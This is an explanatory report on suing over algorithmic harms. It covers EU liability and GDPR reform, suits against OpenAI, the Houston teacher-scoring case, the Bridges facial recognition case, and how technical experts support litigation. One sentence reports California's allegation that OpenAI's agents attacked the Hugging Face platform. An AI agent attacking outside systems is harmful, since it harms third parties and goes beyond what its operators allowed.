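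In 2020, the EU's product liability rules still dated from 1985, and lawyers disagreed about whether they covered software. A new directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers it. Legislators have thus done what Jansen Reventlow hoped courts could do with existing law. American courts have had to decide the question themselves. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims brought against the chatbot company Character.AI after a teenager's suicide to proceed.

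OpenAI now faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms from ChatGPT, as well as suits by states. Florida sued in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states followed in October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading" protections for young users. In November California brought a different kind of suit, alleging that an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

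The state suits could change a large company's practices for millions of people, one of the goals in the lecture. But public officials chose the target and had public money and legal powers that a group like the SyRI coalition lacks. The suits also concern the behaviour of a product rather than decisions about benefits, jobs or loans, so they are a poor guide to what civil society groups can achieve in court.

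### Changes to the law itself

Litigators who rely on existing laws also depend on legislators not changing those laws. Jansen Reventlow mentioned that it is "not an uncommon phenomenon" for legislation to reverse a victory. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. The amendments to the AI Act have been in force since July 2026, while those to the GDPR are still under negotiation.

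The Commission wanted Article 22 to say that automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a conditional permission. The change would weaken the Court of Justice's reading in the SCHUFA case. In March, EDRi welcomed the member states' first compromise, which dropped the proposal (*The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

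The relief was only partly justified. The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), again describes Article 22 as a right, but it would also let a company automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could make it. A lender could then rely on the contract exception without showing that its staff could not assess the application.

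Changes to the right of access could matter just as much, because people use it to gather evidence before they sue. The netzpolitik.org page *Digitaler Omnibus* gives the example of Uber drivers and reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which found that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. The June draft would let organisations refuse requests made with an abusive intention, such as requests intended to harm a judicial procedure. Defendants could try to use that phrase against claimants who are preparing a case.

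The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. They also want to let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of a "legitimate interest", while giving people a right to object. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and that the European Parliament was expected to settle its own in February. That date now looks doubtful. In early December, the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that a split in the largest political group had halted Parliament's talks. For now, the GDPR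 articles that Jansen Reventlow recommended in 2020 are unchanged.

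## What technical researchers can contribute to a lawsuit

In the lecture, Jansen Reventlow invited ethicists to help draw red lines but did not otherwise say how researchers and litigators might divide the work. Her other projects from those years dealt more with collaboration. One of them, Catalysts for Collaboration, which she launched in 2017, was aimed at activists. Dunn, on a University of Leicester blog, traces it to an earlier project, Building Better Bridges for an Open Internet.

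The meeting that the DFF and the AI Now Institute held in Berlin in November 2019 was mainly for lawyers. AI Now's two earlier meetings on the subject had included academics and technologists, but the Berlin participants described in *Litigating algorithms* (Jansen Reventlow, 2019) were litigators from the US, Europe and Latin America, and people who worked on AI policy. Over two days they compared cases, such as a complaint about misleading Google search results and the defence of people who had lost home care after Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, introduced an algorithmic assessment.

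Researchers had a clearer role in two guides the DFF was planning at the time. One would give lawyers in fields such as criminal, employment and immigration law the minimum they needed to know about AI. The other would explain litigation to activists, technologists and data scientists. Less than three months before she spoke to a similar audience in Barcelona, Jansen Reventlow had written that she expected such people to be among the first to notice situations that could become a case.

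The guides were due in the second half of 2020 and came out in January 2021 as a website called Atlas Lab. McCully, who built the site with the technologist Aurum Linh, describes it in *Atlas Lab* (2021) as a library of explanatory articles and a small database of court decisions. According to the Mozilla Foundation, which gave them both fellowships, lawyers could read about topics such as data cleaning, and technologists about legal strategy and building an evidence base. The DFF has since moved on to longer collaborations. *6 Insights from the AI Hub's First 6 Months* (Kekana, 2025) describes a group of about 30 participants who work together on AI litigation.

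### From spotting a harm to explaining it in court

*Strategising together* (McCully, 2022) sets out what technical experts can do at each stage of a case. They can often spot a harm early. *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of German journalists who examined software that scored job applicants' videos for traits such as conscientiousness. They found that adding a bookcase to the background or changing the tint of the picture altered the scores significantly. A rejected applicant, who would have seen at most one score, could hardly have discovered this alone.

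Researchers can then help build the evidence. The Digital Freedom Fund's (DFF) *Strategic Litigation Toolkit* (2022) calls it "often essential" to have technologists on the legal team, because the organisations that build these systems know so much more about them than the people who challenge them. The evidence also has to last, because a company can change its software long before a trial, and then nobody can repeat the test. According to the DFF's *Tech Community Engagement*, the organisation published a report in 2023 on how technologists can better collect, store and share what they find.

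McCully also wants experts to predict how a defendant might get around a ruling. For instance, a company that loses a case under Article 22 of the GDPR might hire someone to approve every automated decision with a click. An expert who foresees this can suggest that the claimants ask for records of how often staff overrule the software. Experts can also judge whether a remedy is technically possible. Correcting a date of birth is easy in a database but much harder in a language model, as noyb's complaints about ChatGPT illustrate.

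Finally, somebody has to explain the technology to the judges. In ACLU v. Reno, the 1997 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down restrictions on indecent material online, Donna Hoffman explained to the lawyers and judges the basics of the internet and how the restrictions might damage it. Experts can also do this from outside the case. In a 2016 submission to the European Court of Human Rights on whether publishers should be liable for what they link to, the Mozilla Foundation used the court's own website to show how much the internet depends on links.

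McCully was announcing two workshops, one for litigators and campaigners and another that also included technologists, and his examples are successes. Two cases about statistical systems give a better idea of which expert evidence persuades a judge.

### The Houston teachers

Jansen Reventlow said that Houston's school district had dismissed 221 teachers in one year on the basis of a statistical model. The district did not renew 221 contracts in the spring of 2011, but only some of the nonrenewal letters cited low scores, according to Amrein-Beardsley and Collins in *Value-Added Assessment System in the Houston Independent School District* (2012). A union officer said more than 100 did, and the district did not respond when the researchers requested the figure. Amrein-Beardsley later dropped the distinction herself in *All sizzle and no steak* (2017), written with Tray Geiger for Phi Delta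 Kappan, so the lecture repeated a simplification that was already in print.

The model produced value-added scores, which estimate how much a teacher has contributed to students' progress on standardised tests. The software company SAS calculated them for Houston. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) explains the method in outline. SAS compared the average progress of a teacher's students with the state average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, which measures how far the estimate could be off by chance:

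index = estimated difference from average ÷ standard error

Suppose a teacher's students progress three points less than average. If the standard error is 4, the index is −0.75, and the teacher's rating is "no detectable difference". If it is 2, the index is −1.5 and the rating is "below". If it is 1, the index is −3 and the rating is "well below", the lowest of five. The standard error tends to shrink as the number of students grows, so the same shortfall can give a teacher with many students a lower rating than a teacher with few. Student performance counted for half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014, and the district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

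Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014. Their experts were Amrein-Beardsley, an education researcher, and Jesse Rothstein, an economist at Berkeley. Amrein-Beardsley summarised their findings in the National Education Policy Center's *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses’ Findings about the EVAAS*. Rothstein built a different value-added model with the district's data and got quite different rankings. He also found that the scores varied widely from year to year and that SAS overstated their precision. Teachers of students still learning English scored lower, but the data could not show whether these teachers taught less well or the model was unfair to them.

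The experts could not check the calculation itself. After months of negotiation, SAS let Rothstein look at its code on a laptop in its lawyer's office in San Francisco, but he still could not reproduce the scores.

This failure was the most useful evidence in the case. In May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith dismissed the claim that the scores were too unreliable to use. Under the US Constitution, a public employer's method only has to be a rational way of pursuing a legitimate aim, and Smith held that even a "blunt tool" can pass that test. Rothstein had also conceded under questioning that there was fairly good evidence the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results.

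But public employees who have a right to their jobs must also get the chance to show that the case against them contains a mistake. Smith relied on an earlier ruling about two air traffic controllers, whose employer dismissed them over drug tests after their urine samples had been destroyed. Like the controllers, the teachers could not check their results, and the district admitted that it did not check the scores either. It had also told teachers that it could not correct one score without paying for a new analysis of the entire district, which might change everyone else's results. Smith did not order SAS to reveal its code. In his view, a public body that cannot reconcile a secret algorithm with its employees' rights has to give up the policy of using it.

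His ruling let this one claim go to trial and dismissed the rest. The parties settled that October. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district promised not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as the teachers cannot independently test or challenge those scores. Jansen Reventlow described a broader promise to stop using the model for personnel decisions in general. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, as Education Week (2017) reported. But it had told the court that it was still considering SAS's model, so the settlement did restrict what it could do next.

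### Facial recognition in South Wales

The Bridges case lacked evidence about bias. South Wales Police used software from the Japanese company NEC to scan the faces of passers-by and compare them with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, supported by Liberty, argued among other things that the police had not properly considered whether the software worked less well for women and ethnic minorities.

His expert was Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University. Jain explained that facial recognition software learns from a collection of faces and may produce more false or missed matches for groups with too few faces in that collection. The police did not seem to know which faces NEC had used, so they could hardly tell whether the software was biased. An NEC manager replied that the collection had roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but that its exact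 make-up was commercially sensitive. In a second statement, Jain said this was not enough to rule out bias. He also admitted that he could not say whether the system discriminated without access to the data.

The Divisional Court, which first heard the case, said in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019) that there was "an air of unreality" about Bridges's argument because nobody had firm evidence that this software discriminated.

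The Court of Appeal disagreed in August 2020, saying in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) that the lower court had "put the cart before the horse". British public authorities have a duty to consider how a policy might affect people of different races and sexes, and to take reasonable steps to find out what they do not know. The police had never tried to find out whether the software was biased, either themselves or through an independent check. NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but it did not release the police from this duty.

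A police officer had reviewed 290 alerts and found that 98.5% of the false ones concerned people he classed as "white north European", which he took as a sign of no bias. The judges saw that he was using the wrong numbers. If the cameras scan 10,000 white people and 100 Black people, and raise 100 false alerts for the white group and two for the Black group, about 98% of the false alerts concern white people, yet a Black passer-by is twice as likely to trigger one. To calculate the rates, the police would have needed to know who had walked past without triggering an alert, but they deleted those images almost immediately to protect people's privacy. A test under controlled conditions would avoid this problem.

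The court declared that the police had breached their equality duty and also found breaches of privacy and data protection law. It did not find that the software was biased, and it expressly declined to choose between Jain and the NEC manager. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, see the central question as whether the government or the person affected has to test a government algorithm. Jain's evidence that he could not tell whether the software was biased had looked like a weakness in the lower court, but it helped on appeal because the law required the police to do the testing.

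### Why American claimants often fail

Claimants who can't rely on such a duty have a harder time, especially against private companies. Metcalf and colleagues call American courts both "the primary route" and "the primary roadblock" for people whom algorithms have harmed. They blame missing documentation, the rules on standing and disputes over expert evidence.

Metcalf and colleagues' main example of missing documentation is Newman v. Google. Black video makers sued because YouTube had put their videos in a restricted mode, which hid them from minors and cost the makers advertising income. As evidence of racial bias, they cited Google's dismissal of the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who they said had complained about biased filtering tools. The judge replied that there was no way of knowing whether YouTube used those tools. Google had no obligation to document how YouTube's filters worked.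 Metcalf and colleagues add that companies have a reason not to study the harm they cause, because they can be liable for dangers they knew about.

To have standing in a federal court, a claimant needs an injury that is concrete, personal and either actual or imminent. Algorithmic harms fit this test poorly because their cause often lies in data about a whole group. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a faulty facial recognition match, could sue over his own arrest but not over the biased data behind such matches. An individual claim can still achieve more than compensation. When Detroit settled with Williams in 2024, it agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based solely on a facial recognition result.

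A judge must admit expert evidence before a jury hears it. Under the Daubert standard, the judge considers whether the expert's method is testable, whether other researchers have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong and whether the field generally accepts it. Researchers still disagree about how to measure the effects of algorithms, and a defendant can use those disagreements to have an expert's evidence excluded.

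The Houston teachers overcame all three obstacles, but their position was unusually good. Their employer was a public body, their contracts gave them a legal interest in their jobs, and a realistic threat of dismissal was enough for them to seek an injunction. They also made the lack of documentation their main argument. A job applicant rejected by a private company's hiring software usually has none of these advantages.

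As a remedy, Metcalf and colleagues propose impact assessments modeled on American environmental law. A developer would have to study a system's likely effects and submit the results to a public agency. People could then sue the agency for accepting a poor assessment, which is easier than proving that the company harmed them personally. Metcalf and colleagues also want the public and researchers to have access to the documentation.

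Bridges suggests that this could work, since the British judges could check whether the police had investigated bias without deciding whether the software was biased. But a duty to investigate does not stop the police from using the software once they have complied. Environmental law has also become a less promising model since Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County (2025), in which the US Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies over what an environmental assessment covers.

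### How far this applies to Europe

The obstacles that Metcalf and colleagues describe are lower in Europe, as they partly acknowledge. They mention drivers who used the GDPR in Dutch courts to make the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola disclose data about the drivers' earnings, assignments and suspensions. The Court of Justice has since strengthened the right to an explanation. Standing can also be easier to establish, as it was for the interest groups in the SyRI case.

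European researchers still face much of the same problem with evidence. The GDPR entitles people to information about how a system treated them, but proving discrimination usually requires data on how it treated everyone else. Claimants such as drivers or tenants can pool their data, but the people who volunteer may not be typical. Secrecy also remains a strong defence. The SyRI coalition won its case without learning whether the risk model was biased.

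### Different timetables and standards of proof

Even with full access to a system, researchers and lawyers may need different things from the evidence. Litigators and researchers met at a workshop in January 2024 to discuss this. According to CAT Lab's *Building Bridges for Science in Technology Litigation* (2025), researchers who study digital technology lack the established ways of producing evidence for courts that medical and environmental scientists have. Miller's *New Tools Move Faster than New Rules* (2025), which came out of the workshop, describes how lawyers and researchers work at different paces and in a different order. A lawyer has to meet deadlines and state a claim early, whereas a researcher may need years to reach a conclusion. Miller also found that the two professions think differently about causes and evidence, and considered this difference legitimate and even necessary.

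*How Science Can Inform Technology Accountability* (2025), by Nathan Matias and Jon Penney, also came out of the workshop. It discusses a lawsuit that a large group of US states brought against Meta in 2023 over young people's mental health. Iyer (2025) explains in *Bridging the Gap Between Litigation and Science* that the states alleged the company had ignored and hidden its own research. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Matias and Penney offer tools for measuring how a technology affects its users. Such measurements typically give an average effect across many people, but a court may have to decide whether a product harmed one particular teenager, and a small average effect provides little evidence either way.

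Judges can also misread statistics. In a Tennessee case about value-added scores, which Smith cited in the Houston ruling, a federal court noted that a civil claim only has to be more likely true than not. It equated this with a confidence level of 51%, and concluded that scores with a confidence level of 68% must be good enough. But a 68% confidence level corresponds to a cut-off of one standard error, not to a 68% chance that a teacher's rating is right. If every teacher in a district were exactly average, that cut-off would still rate about a third of them above or below average. An expert witness could easily have explained this to the court.

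Speed is harder to fix. According to the University of Cambridge, Matias and the psychologist Amy Orben argued in *Science* in 2025 that research on digital harms is stuck in a "failing cycle" and is too slow to help hold companies to account. One way around the delay is for the party that sues to do its own testing. Before New Mexico sued Meta in 2023, state investigators set up accounts posing as children and recorded what happened to them, much as researchers do when they audit a platform from outside. A jury has since found Meta liable for misleading users about the safety of its apps, according to Völkerrechtsblog. A state can order such tests when its case needs them, while a civil society group usually has to find a researcher who has already done the work or can start at once.
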